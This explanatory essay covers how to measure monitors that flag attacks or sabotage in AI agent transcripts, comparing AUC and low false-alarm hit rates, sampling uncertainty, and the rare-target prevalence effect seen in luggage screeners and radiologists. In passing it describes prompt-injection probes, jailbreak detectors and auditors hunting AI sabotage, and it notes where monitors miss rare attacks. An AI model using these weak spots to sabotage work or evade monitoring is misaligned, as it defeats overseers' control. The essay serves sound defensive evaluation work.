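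Cacioli's figures also show that d_a can fail. For the Mistral model at a temperature of 1, d_a was 1.97, which would correspond to an AUC of 0.92 if both sets of scores formed bell curves. The measured AUC was 0.71. Part of the gap comes from how Cacioli grouped the scores, since a different grouping gave d_a values of 1.45 to 1.59 for this model across temperatures. Even these lower values would imply an AUC of about 0.85 or more, so bell curves of any width seem to fit the scores badly. A developer with a monitor's full set of scores can check whether the zROC is roughly straight before relying on d_a.

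### Two ROC curves that cross

AUC can be calculated without assuming bell curves and does not change with the threshold, but the monitor with the higher AUC can still be the worse one at the threshold developers use. The ROC curves of the two monitors in the table cross at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The running example has the higher AUC, 0.98 against 0.96, because it catches more attacks at every false-alarm rate above 1%. At a rate of 0.1%, though, it catches only 46% of attacks, while the other monitor catches 59%. Developers who can review only one in a thousand honest transcripts would therefore choose the worse monitor if they relied on AUC. They would make the same mistake with d_a, because for bell curves d_a = √2 × z(AUC), so the two measures rank monitors in the same order.

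False-alarm rates below 1% account for at most one hundredth of the area under the curve (AUC). A monitor that caught nothing at false-alarm rates below 1% and everything at rates of 1% or more would have an AUC of 0.99, higher than the running example's, but it would be useless to anyone who needed a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

Medical statisticians have long dealt with this problem. *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019) explains that screening tests require very low false-alarm rates, and that such needs led to the partial AUC, the area under only a chosen stretch of the curve. *Simultaneous inference for partial areas under receiver operating curves* (2021) notes that curves can rank in one order in the centre of the plot and in the reverse order in another part. It also objects to fixing only the false-alarm rate, because tests with different curves then have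 different minimum hit rates, even though the clinical need is the same. Another option is to compute the area with the false-alarm rate on a logarithmic scale, so that the range from 0.1% to 1% is as wide as the range from 1% to 10%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, report a log-space AUC for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

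Both of these areas still average over thresholds that nobody will use. The most direct alternative is the hit rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, such as the 75% at 1% in the running example. It describes one threshold that a developer might choose, and it requires no assumptions about the shape of the curves. The developer should base the false-alarm rate on how many false alarms the reviewers can handle, and should fix it before seeing the results, because the two monitors in the table tie at 1% and choosing another rate could make either one look better.

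*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows how far the two kinds of measure can diverge. In one experiment, after a small language model agent read a tool's output containing planted instructions, a probe predicted whether the agent would carry them out. The agent made ten attempts at each case. One version of the probe reached an AUC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to keep false alarms within 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which at least one attempt was unsafe. At a threshold meant to keep them within 10%, it caught four.

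This contrast is a little too stark. The AUC of 0.92 is for single attempts, whereas hits and false alarms are counted over whole cases. An alarm on any safe attempt counts as a false alarm, which pushes the threshold up. Gao's main version of the probe had an AUC of 0.80 measured by case and caught two of the 38 unsafe cases. Those 38 cases also fell short of the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance.

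The reversal can also happen within a single monitoring task. In an exploratory analysis of monitors that predict whether a model will refuse a request, Gao trained one specifically for false-alarm rates up to 10%. Its AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% threshold it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. A variant trained for the 5% threshold caught only 57%, compared with 72% for the original monitor, so training for low false-alarm rates doesn't reliably improve detection at those rates.

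### How uncertain is the hit rate at 1%?

AUC is fairly stable because it compares every attack with every honest transcript. The hit rate at a 1% false-alarm rate is less stable because it depends on the threshold, and only the few highest-scoring honest transcripts determine where that falls. In a test with 300 honest transcripts, three would score above the threshold.

The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval is the standard way to express the uncertainty in such a count. For three alarms, its lower end is the true rate at which three or more would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the true rate at which three or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to a result in Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2, where 4 of 328 test prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The interval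 runs from 0.33% to 3.09%.

If a monitor raises 3 alarms in 300 honest transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for its true false-alarm rate runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. In the running example, the monitor catches about 55% of attacks when the true rate is 0.2% and about 87% when it is 2.9%. Two teams could therefore test the same monitor on separate samples of 300 honest transcripts and report hit rates of 55% and 87%, both "at 1% false alarms", without either team making a mistake.

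Collecting additional honest transcripts narrows the range of possible hit rates, but slowly. With 30 false alarms in 3,000 honest transcripts, the same calculation gives a hit rate between about 70% and 79%. If the developer wants a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 3,000 honest transcripts again leave only three above the threshold, and the hit rate could be from about 30% to 60%.

These ranges leave out the uncertainty from the limited number of attacks. With 75 hits in 100 attacks, the exact interval for the hit rate at that threshold is 65% to 83%. Adding attacks narrows this interval but doesn't help locate the threshold, so a test with thousands of attacks and 300 honest transcripts would still be imprecise.

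A test with no false alarms also doesn't show that the true false-alarm rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent honest transcripts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence limit of roughly 3/n. Kaur uses this rule of three to calculate that 0 events in 520 trials are consistent with a true rate of up to 0.57%. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without an event.

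The same formula gives the smallest number of honest cases that can support a threshold. Gao needed at least 59 independent honest cases to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate was no higher than 5%, and at least 29 for a limit of 10%. A limit of 1% would require 299. Gao's test of an agent working in a web browser had only 23, so no threshold qualified and the monitor raised no alarms. Reporting this as a false-alarm rate of zero would have been misleading.

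At these minimum sizes, the only safe threshold is the highest honest score in the sample, which lowers the hit rate. If the running example's users had 300 honest transcripts and wanted 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate was at most 1%, they would have to set the threshold so that no transcript exceeded it. The hit rate would then typically be about 57% instead of 75%. Something similar happened in another of Gao's tests, which used 69 honest inputs to set the threshold. One monitor had an AUC of 0.96 but a hit rate of only 64% at the threshold meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate. Its actual false-alarm rate was 0.7%. Much of the apparent weakness came from the small sample, and a larger one would have allowed a lower threshold.

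All these intervals apply only if the honest cases in deployment resemble those in the test. In Gao's experiment with planted instructions, 100 honest cases had put the upper limit on one threshold's false alarm rate at 8.9%, but 14 of 75 new cases (19%) raised false alarms. Chance would produce a result that bad less than 0.2% of the time, so the new cases must have differed from those used to set the threshold.

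### Many transcripts of the same task

Test sets often contain many transcripts of each task, because running an agent again takes less work than designing a new task. Transcripts of the same task aren't independent. For example, if an honest task requires deleting old backups, a monitor that gives one run a high suspicion score for this will probably give the others high scores too, so ten such runs provide little more information about the false-alarm rate than one.

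The usual correction divides the number of transcripts by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the average number of transcripts per task and ρ is the correlation between scores or verdicts on the same task. If ρ is 0, every transcript counts in full. If ρ is 1, each task counts once. Even weak correlation adds up when m is large. With 25 transcripts per task and a ρ of 0.1, as Kaur points out, the sample is worth about 29% of its nominal size.

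Measured correlations can be higher than that. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which counts how often language models name individuals in their answers, found a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. With 20 answers per prompt, its 2,400 answers gave as much information as about 407 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a method for calculating standard errors when test questions come in related groups, and found that accounting for the groups made the errors up to three times as large. Tripling the standard error is equivalent to discarding eight ninths of the data.

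Suppose the 300 honest transcripts in the running example came from 30 tasks with ten runs each. If the correlation between runs of the same task were 0.258, the transcripts would provide about as much information as 90 independent ones, and 1% of 90 is less than one transcript. Kaur warns against using the reduced number to calculate the exact interval, which is valid only for whole numbers of independent trials, and recommends statistical models that represent the correlation directly.

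Another approach is to resample whole groups of related cases instead of single ones. Shenoy and colleagues resampled both experiments and auditors, since each audit shares its experiment and its auditor with other audits. The auditors' AUC rose from 0.51 after 30 minutes to 0.59 after 90, but the 95% interval for the change ran from −0.13 to +0.24, so the extra hour may have made no difference.

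The unit of a false-alarm rate also matters. Hollinsworth and colleagues limited false alarms to 1% of honest steps, but a single run has many steps. If alarms at each step were independent, 39% of honest 50-step runs would raise at least one false alarm. If the alarms were all concentrated in the same few runs, as few as 1% of honest runs would raise one. Gao shows that the rate per step cannot determine where the rate per run falls between these two figures, however many steps a test includes. A developer whose reviewers read whole runs therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate on whole runs.

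## Why do people miss rare targets in luggage and other images?

The calculations so far assume that a monitor's hit and false-alarm rates stay fixed as the share of attacks changes. That is reasonable for software that compares each score with a fixed threshold. But people usually miss a larger share of targets when targets become rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. They have studied it mostly in visual search, where an observer looks for a target among other objects in an image.

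Radiologists had raised the question earlier, but most of the psychological research goes back to an experiment published in 2005 by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, describe it as a simulated luggage search in which volunteers looked for tools on a noisy background. A tool was present in 50%, 10% or 1% of the images. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, report that volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. The miss rate at 10% was between those two.

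An ideal observer also misses more targets when they are rare. In the running example, if misses and false alarms are equally bad, its miss rate would rise from 7% to 51% over the same range of base rates. If the volunteers could tell targets from non-targets about as well as this observer, they raised their threshold by less than was needed to minimize errors. Even so, a test with frequent targets overestimates the share of targets that the same people will catch when targets are rare.

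The error could be large. If discriminability is constant, a rise in the miss rate from 7% to 30% corresponds to a threshold shift of about 0.95 standard deviations. The same shift would cut the hit rate of Shenoy and colleagues' auditors from 51% to about 18%, and their false-alarm rate from 31% to about 7%. The size of the shift comes from a very different task, so this is an illustration rather than a forecast.

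### Two thresholds

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, explain the effect with two thresholds. An observer inspects items one at a time and reports a target if the evidence for an item exceeds a decision criterion. If no item exceeds it, a quitting threshold determines when the observer stops searching and reports that there is no target. When targets are rare, observers require more evidence to call an item a target, and they stop searching sooner.

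A simpler explanation would be habit. If the answer is nearly always "no target", people may get used to giving it quickly and sometimes give it before they have looked properly. Wolfe and Van Wert tested this by putting a target in 98% of simulated bags, so that "target" became the habitual answer. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2010) reproduces in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, false alarms rose, as a looser criterion would predict, but the frequent "target" answers did not become faster. Wolfe and Van Wert also found that the criterion and the time people took to give up changed with the base rate, but d′ and the time they took to find a target did not.

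Another version of the habit explanation is that people see the target but press the wrong key. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let observers correct their last answer, and the prevalence effect disappeared. Peltier and Becker (2017) recount in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* that other researchers could not replicate this. Mitroff also later reported the prevalence effect in other data. Pressing the wrong key probably explains some misses in some tasks, but not most misses.

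Eye tracking gives more direct support for the two thresholds. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reviews studies in which people looked at fewer objects per image when targets were rare, as expected if they quit searching earlier. People were also less likely to recognise a target after looking straight at it, which fits a stricter criterion.

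Peltier and Becker's own experiment suggests that when people stop searching matters a great deal. They asked 141 students to find a letter T among 24 items, most of them distorted Ls. Scores, calculated as the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, averaged 0.56 when half the displays contained a T and 0.40 when 10% did. At the lower base rate, students' scores correlated at 0.79 with how long they searched before correctly answering that there was no target. Scores at the two base rates correlated at 0.67, so a test with frequent targets gave a fair idea of who would do well with rare ones, though it overestimated how well they would do.

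The two thresholds also affect the standard measures differently. Suppose a bag holds 12 objects, and the screener recognises 90% of the targets they look at and mistakes 0.5% of harmless objects for targets. If the screener inspects all 12 objects, the hit rate is 90% and about 5.8% of harmless bags raise an alarm, for a d′ of 2.85. If the screener stops after eight, the hit rate drops to 60% and the false-alarm rate to about 3.9%, for a d′ of 2.0. These figures ignore the occasional alarm for the wrong object in a bag with a target. The screener still judges each object as accurately as before, but stopping early makes the results for whole bags look like a stricter criterion combined with poorer discriminability.

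### How large is the shift?

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), is the largest synthesis of this research. It covers 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between searches in which 1% to 30% of images contained a target and searches in which 40% to 60% did. It reports effect sizes as Hedges' g, the difference between the two conditions' means in standard deviations.

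Observers were much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare. For the criterion, g was −1.80 (95% interval −2.14 to −1.46), a very large effect by the standards of psychology. The sign is negative because Caruso and colleagues subtracted the value for rare targets from the value for frequent ones. For d′, g was 0.13 (interval −0.11 to 0.37), so there was no reliable change. The criterion shifted more when the gap between the two base rates was larger, which suggests that people adjust to the actual base rate rather than simply switching into a "rare target" mode.

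Caruso and colleagues estimate that the effect in a new study would probably be between −3.50 and −0.10. The direction of the effect is therefore about as well established as any finding in this field, but its size varies a lot between tasks.

The average is also probably too high. Smaller studies reported larger shifts than bigger, more precise ones, as would happen if small studies with weak results tended to stay unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between tasks are the more likely reason. However, they included only published, peer-reviewed work, and could analyse fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons because the other publications did not report enough data. Even so, reducing an effect of this size to zero would take an implausible number of missing studies.

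The unchanged d′ doesn't rule out a loss of discriminability when targets are rare. Sterchi and colleagues found that professional luggage screeners have ROC slopes of about 0.5 to 0.6, and with slopes below 1 the usual d′ rises when the criterion becomes stricter. With a slope of 0.6, a criterion shift that cut hits from 93% to 70% would by itself raise d′ by about 0.6. If d′ stays flat despite such a shift, observers may have lost some real discriminability, for instance by stopping early. The meta-analysis can't be used to check this because it uses only the equal-width formula.

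Professionals (radiologists and transport security officers) did not differ reliably from novices, and studies have found the prevalence effect in both professions. This result gives no support to the hope that training and a sense of responsibility protect people from the effect, though it does not prove that expertise makes no difference.

There is little evidence on how often people miss targets at the base rates that matter most in practice. Most of the low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2% to 5% of images, and few went below 1%. One reason is the number of images needed, since at a base rate of 0.1% an observer has to search about 20,000 images to encounter 20 targets. Real threats are even rarer. The US Transportation Security Administration stopped 5,028 firearms at checkpoints in the first nine months of 2024, while screening hundreds of millions of passengers.

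### What feedback does

In many laboratory experiments, observers get feedback after every image on whether they were right. When targets are rare, the feedback is mostly that they were right to report nothing, so they learn how rare targets are and become even more reluctant to report one. In Caruso and colleagues' data, the criterion shift was 0.97 larger, in units of g, in studies with feedback after every image than in studies without it.

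This result would be weak evidence on its own. The 95% interval runs from −1.86 to −0.08, and Caruso and colleagues ran 24 such regressions, so about one would reach significance by chance even if nothing they tested mattered. But several experiments that varied feedback directly support it. The prevalence effect appeared only with feedback when people looked for road hazards and when they judged whether two photographs showed the same unfamiliar face. When novices and experts identified blast cells (immature blood cells that can indicate leukaemia), feedback produced a strong shift in both groups, and neither group shifted significantly without it.

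Without feedback, people may shift in the opposite direction. David Levari and colleagues reported in 2018 that when people judged one case at a time, such as whether a dot was blue, a face threatening or a research proposal unethical, they widened the category as clear examples became rarer, an effect called prevalence-induced concept change. For instance, they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. A later study by Lyu and colleagues, including Levari and Wolfe, found that in similar tasks, as examples became rarer, people widened the category without feedback and narrowed it with feedback.

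Caruso and colleagues suggest that people who keep answering "no" without feedback begin to doubt their idea of the target, and so become more willing to answer "yes". This seems to require a category with a vague boundary. The effect was weak in a task of classifying skin lesions, and in most search tasks removing feedback has reduced or eliminated the usual shift toward "no" without reversing it. A search target such as the letter T is harder to reinterpret than sabotage, since a weak training procedure in a research record could also be an honest choice. An auditor of AI work who seldom learns the truth could therefore become either more or less willing to call something sabotage.

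Airport screeners get little natural feedback, because a screener who misses a knife usually never finds out. Caruso and colleagues therefore warn that experiments with constant feedback may overstate the prevalence effect in real screening.

### Screeners at work

Wolfe and colleagues tested newly trained US checkpoint officers in a study published in 2013, which Hopkin describes in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. The officers searched five sets of bags. Banned objects were frequent in the fourth set and rare in the others. The officers found a larger share of the objects in the fourth set, and some of the improvement carried over to the fifth. Practice may account for part of this, since the frequent set came late. Because the officers were new, the result is weak evidence about people with years of experience.

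For much rarer targets, the best data come from a phone game called Airport Scanner, in which players search virtual bags for illegal items. Mitroff and Biggs' *The ultra-rare-item effect* used data from more than 20 million of these searches, according to Medical Xpress' *Screeners miss the really rare stuff* (2013). Of the 78 illegal items, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

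Detection rose with the logarithm of the particular item's frequency, so each tenfold increase in that frequency added roughly the same number of percentage points to the hit rate. A player could come across illegal items quite often and still miss nearly three quarters of one rare kind. An overall base rate can therefore be a poor guide to how well people will find an unusual type of target.

Game players have less at stake and less training than screeners. The gap of 65 percentage points may also not be due to rarity alone, because the rare items were different objects from the common ones. They may have been harder to see, or players may not have learned what they looked like.

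Miss rates have been even higher in undercover government tests. Peltier and Becker cite rates of up to 95% for baggage screeners, a figure from a 2015 ABC News report on tests by the US Department of Homeland Security. Testers got mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts.

These tests are more realistic than laboratory studies because the screeners were doing their ordinary jobs and did not know they were being tested. They are strong evidence that the checkpoints caught few of the testers' items, but poor evidence about the prevalence effect, since nobody ran the same test with frequent targets for comparison. Some misses may have had other causes, because testers who know the procedures can choose good hiding places or carry items on their bodies, where detection does not depend on reading an X-ray image. A count of misses also gives no false-alarm rate,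 so we cannot tell whether the screeners discriminated badly or set their criterion too high.

Donnelly and colleagues point out that checkpoint screeners also look for other prohibited items, such as liquids, which turn up far more often than weapons. Screeners therefore find prohibited items much more often than they encounter serious threats. Given the results from the phone game, however, finding water bottles often may not help them much in detecting explosives.

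### Artificial threats in live images

Many countries require a system called threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system immediately displays a message that the threat was artificial. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, by Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), describes the main uses as training screeners and checking their individual performance. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

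The system also raises the base rate that screeners experience. Donnelly and colleagues mention one published study of screeners at work in which 4% of images contained an artificial threat. If only one bag in 10,000 contained a real threat, d′ were 3, and misses and false alarms were equally bad, the best threshold would catch about 6% of threats. If 4% of bags contained an artificial threat, and the screener cared as much about missing those as about missing real ones, the best threshold would catch 67% of threats and flag about 0.5% of harmless bags. Screeners have a reason to care about artificial threats, because the ones they miss count against them.

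There is little evidence that using artificial threats works in practice. Becker and colleagues cite research in which screeners detected more threats at airports with the system than at airports without it, and called the job more engaging. But airports that adopt a system early may differ from others in staff, equipment or management, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the artificial threats. Much of the performance data is classified, so it is difficult for outsiders to check.

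A screener's score also measures only how well that person finds pictures from the system's library, not threats that the library lacks. The score would be too high if the inserted pictures looked slightly unnatural or if screeners learned to recognize them.

### Fewer misses, and at what price

Researchers have tried many ways to reduce the prevalence effect, and most have failed. Making people wait before answering did not remove it, and neither did showing them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. Having two people search the same image reduced it in one study but not in another.

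When observers had to pick the item that looked most like a target, and could not answer "none", they found rare targets as reliably as common ones. But this method produces the equivalent of a false alarm on every image without a target. The prevalence effect returned when researchers added a second step, in which observers decided whether the item they had picked was a target.

The remedies that reduce misses do not all have the same effect on false alarms:

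| Remedy | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Burst of frequent targets, luggage images | Fewer | More |
| Burst of frequent targets, letters | Fewer | No detectable change |
| Feedback that reports invented misses | Fewer | More |
| Higher rewards for rare targets | Fewer in some studies | Should rise in theory |
| Choosing the most target-like item | No prevalence effect | One on every image without a target |
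| Probe trials, letters | Fewer, for targets like the probes | No detectable change |

In a set of experiments by Wolfe and colleagues in 2007, only one of seven remedies helped. Partway through a long search for rare guns and knives without feedback, observers got a short burst of images in which half contained a target, with feedback after each one. Afterwards they found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms, which Peltier and Becker read as a criterion shift with no gain in discriminability. Jeremy Schwark and colleagues instead gave observers false feedback, telling them that they had missed a target on 20% of the images where they had correctly reported none. This also increased both hits and false alarms.

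Peltier and Becker count the extra false alarms as a drawback, though they may be worth accepting where a miss is much worse than a false alarm. Giving observers false information about their own errors is a separate problem, because they may overcorrect. In a mammogram experiment by Kunar and colleagues, exaggerated reports of misses made people too ready to report a cancer.

Rewards are a more open way to change the criterion. In the rule for the best threshold, raising the value of a hit has the same effect as making targets more common. Hadjipanayi and colleagues had people search for any of three targets that differed in how often they appeared, and paid them in points towards a £25 lottery. When the rarer targets earned more points, people missed fewer of them and found them faster than when all targets earned the same. How often a target appeared still affected performance more than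 its reward did, at least with stakes this small. Hadjipanayi and colleagues also review an earlier study that found higher rewards fully restored detection of rare targets, and two others that contradicted it.

### Probe trials

Becker and colleagues' probe trials are close to a laboratory version of threat image projection. Observers searched for a letter T among 12 items, with a T in 10% of displays and no feedback. In one condition, the researchers scattered 50 probe displays among the 250 ordinary ones. Every probe contained a T, which was circled in red after the observer answered. In another, the extra displays came in a single burst, and half of them contained a T. Both methods raised the hit rate on the ordinary displays, and neither detectably changed the false-alarm rate, which stayed below 2.2% throughout.

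Becker and colleagues conclude that probes probably improve discriminability rather than only shifting the criterion. The false-alarm rates are weak evidence for this because they were so low. In the last of the four experiments, probes raised the hit rate from 68.7% to 74.4%. A criterion shift large enough to do that would raise a 1% false-alarm rate to only about 1.5%. The average false-alarm rate in the first experiment had a standard error of 0.45 percentage points, so a half-point increase could easily have gone unnoticed. The same problem may explain why bursts raised false alarms with luggage images, which are harder to judge, but not with letters.

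Better evidence comes from an eye-tracking experiment with 32 observers and 24 items per display, in which probes raised the hit rate from 68.0% to 75.6%. The share of targets that observers never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, while the share they looked at but failed to recognise did not change significantly. Observers inspected about the same number of items before giving up, 16.8 with probes and 16.5 without. Neither of the two thresholds seems to have moved much. Instead, observers looked first at items that resembled the targets in the probes.

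In the other three experiments, observers did search for longer before answering that there was no target, so an effect on the quitting threshold remains possible. Probes without feedback still helped observers find the target that most probes contained, which suggests that detection depends on how common people believe a target to be.

However, the benefit was limited to targets that appeared in the probes. In an experiment with 160 observers, the target could be either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how many of the probes contained each. When all the probes contained one letter, observers became better at finding that letter but not the other. They improved slightly at finding a target that appeared in only 20% of the probes.

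If the same holds for luggage, a library of artificial guns and knives would do little to help people detect a new type of bomb. Becker and colleagues chose letters with no shared features to isolate the effect, whereas real weapons have more features in common. They think a varied set of probes might prepare people to look for weapons in general, but they have not tested this. In a more realistic setting, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials (images with known targets) was no better than having two people screen each image.

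## Do radiologists perform in the clinic as they do on test sets?

Radiologists who screen women for breast cancer in North America encounter three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016). At that rate, a test with 50 cancers would need about 14,000 mammograms, and a radiologist reads a few thousand a year. Researchers therefore usually run a reader study, in which radiologists interpret an enriched test set where a tenth to half of the cases are cancers. Each radiologist decides whether to call each woman back for further tests. A hit is calling back a woman with cancer, and a false alarm is calling back a woman without it.

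Researchers disagree about whether test-set results carry over to the clinic. Some studies found that radiologists miss many more cancers in the clinic than on a test set, while others found that they do better in the clinic.

### The same mammograms, read twice

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) made the most direct comparison in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. They inserted 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists at a large academic hospital. Because they spread the insertions over nine months, the share of cancers in the workload rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. Each mammogram had a fictitious name and went to one radiologist. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a session of about three hours, this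 time knowing it was an experiment.

The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. False alarms rose from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory, though chance could explain that difference. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so most of the clinical misses were cancers that a radiologist could have seen.

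The setting changed along with the base rate, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. Evans and colleagues could not avoid this, because radiologists would have noticed if half of their patients had cancer, and a laboratory study with a 1% base rate would have required thousands of normal cases. They argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the difference, since radiologists should try harder for patients they believe to be real.

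Wolfe suggests that perhaps half of the cancers missed in screening are missed because cancer is rare. Finding them would also mean more false alarms, and it isn't obvious whether the trade would be worthwhile. Suppose 1,000 women are screened, 3.5 of them have cancer, and the rates from this study apply to all of them. If radiologists read as they did in the laboratory, they would find about 0.6 more cancers and call back about 70 more healthy women, or roughly 110 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found.

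### Changing only the base rate

Ten years earlier, David Gur and colleagues had kept the setting constant and varied the base rate. Fourteen radiologists read sets of chest images with five different base rates of lung abnormalities, and the base rate had no effect on AUC, according to *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set* (Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2017).

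Gallas, Chen and colleagues, in *Impact of Prevalence and Case Distribution in Lab-based Diagnostic Imaging Studies*, found the same for mammograms. Most of them work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. They ran five reader studies, each with 20 radiologists, using images from a large clinical trial that had compared digital with film mammography. Before reading, the radiologists got a description of how common cancer was in their set.

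Three of the five studies used a mix of harmless cases similar to that in screening, with cancer in 11%, 27% and 46% of cases. The radiologists ranked the cases about equally well in all three, with AUCs of 0.70, 0.72 and 0.71 for digital images and 0.73, 0.73 and 0.74 for film. But they called more women back when cancer was more common. From the lowest base rate to the highest, the hit rate for digital images rose from 68% to 75% and the false-alarm rate from 39% to 47%.

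Ordinary clinical work also provides some evidence of this. Willis (2012) studied junior doctors interpreting X-rays and found that their hit and false-alarm rates may change with the base rate. Willis considers the most plausible explanation to be that the doctors adjusted their threshold in response to the results of earlier tests.

### One ROC curve, different thresholds

Gur's and Evans's results are compatible if the rarity of cancer only makes radiologists adopt a stricter threshold on the same ROC curve. Radiologists would then miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms, while AUC would stay the same.

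The table gives d′ and c for each pair of rates, calculated with the equal-width formulas. The clinical trial's figures are for women with dense breasts, the group Gallas and colleagues drew their cases from.

| Readings | Share with cancer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallas and colleagues, digital, laboratory | 46% | 75% | 47% | 0.75 | −0.30 |
| Gallas and colleagues, digital, laboratory | 11% | 68% | 39% | 0.75 | −0.09 |
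| Gallas and colleagues, film, laboratory | 11% | 69% | 41% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Clinical trial, film | 0.8% | 44% | 10% | 1.13 | +0.72 |
| Clinical trial, digital | 0.8% | 57% | 9% | 1.52 | +0.58 |
| Evans and colleagues, laboratory | 50% | 88% | 27% | 1.79 | −0.28 |
| Evans and colleagues, clinic | about 1% | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | +0.16 |

The first two rows differ almost purely by a criterion shift. The film results also fit a criterion shift if we allow the signal and noise distributions to have unequal widths. A stricter criterion inflates d′ when the slope of the zROC is below 1, which could explain why d′ for film rises from 0.72 in the laboratory to 1.13 in the trial. With a slope of 0.6, the value that Sterchi and colleagues used for luggage screeners, d_a is 0.77 in the laboratory and 0.75 in the trial. On this calculation, a stricter criterion accounts for the whole drop in the share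 of cancers that film readers caught, from 69% in the laboratory to 44% in the trial.

The laboratory and trial results agree less well for digital images. With the same slope, d_a is 0.77 in the laboratory and 1.19 in the trial. The difference probably comes from equipment rather than base rates, since Gallas and colleagues did not have the trial's image-processing software and their displays were not calibrated.

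Evans and colleagues' results are harder to explain by a criterion shift alone. If discriminability had stayed at the laboratory level of 1.79, a threshold strict enough to miss 30% of cancers would have produced about 10% false alarms in the clinic, but the actual rate was 20%. Allowing the signal and noise distributions to have unequal widths makes the problem worse. The laboratory and clinical points would lie on one zROC line only if its slope were about 2.8, and slopes measured in people searching images are usually below 1. So in the clinic the radiologists seem to have discriminated less well and also been more reluctant to raise an alarm. They may have discriminated less well because they stopped searching earlier, as people did in laboratory searches. But with only 50 cancers and 50 normal cases, the clinical d′ has a standard error of about 0.27, so the drop of 0.42 could also be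 chance.

Other evidence doesn't fit a fixed ROC curve either. Gallas and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Thomas Egglin and Alvan Feinstein, in which radiologists looked for blood clots in the lungs at base rates of 20% and 60%. Their AUC differed significantly between the two base rates.

A later analysis of the radiologists' confidence ratings in Gur's experiment found that they did change with the base rate, which Evans and colleagues took as a sign of a criterion shift. But according to Miglioretti and colleagues, the radiologists were *more* confident that an abnormality was present in the sets with lower base rates, which is the opposite of what happened in the clinic. Psychologists have seen people widen a category in a similar way when they judge rare cases without feedback, though nobody has shown that this explains the radiologists' ratings.

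No study has measured AUC in one group of radiologists at both a laboratory and a clinical base rate while keeping everything else the same. The lowest base rate in Gallas and colleagues' experiments was 11%, compared with about 0.3% in screening. AUC stayed constant at base rates from 11% to 46%, which is encouraging, but it is an extrapolation to assume that it stays constant down to the screening rate.

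### The laboratory effect

Gur and colleagues later compared the clinic with the laboratory directly, and their result seems to contradict Evans's. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists each read 276 to 300 mammograms in the laboratory, some of which they had interpreted themselves in the clinic and the rest of which none of them had seen. On average they performed significantly better in the clinic (P = 0.035), and their performance varied less from one radiologist to another there.

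A newer Swedish study, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), supports the same conclusion. Three radiologists reread 758 mammograms from ordinary screening, half of them from women with cancer. The original readers had caught 61% of the cancers and called back 1.6% of the healthy women. The new readers caught 81% and called back 33%. They weren't told how common cancer was in the sample, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think they gradually realised it was common and unintentionally lowered their threshold.

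The criterion c fell from +0.93 in the clinic to −0.22 on the test set, a much larger shift than in Evans's study. But d′ also fell, from 2.4 to 1.3, and even with a slope of 0.6, d_a falls from about 1.9 to 1.4. The Swedish radiologists therefore discriminated better in the clinic than on the test set, which is the opposite of what Evans's study found, if the difference in that study is real.

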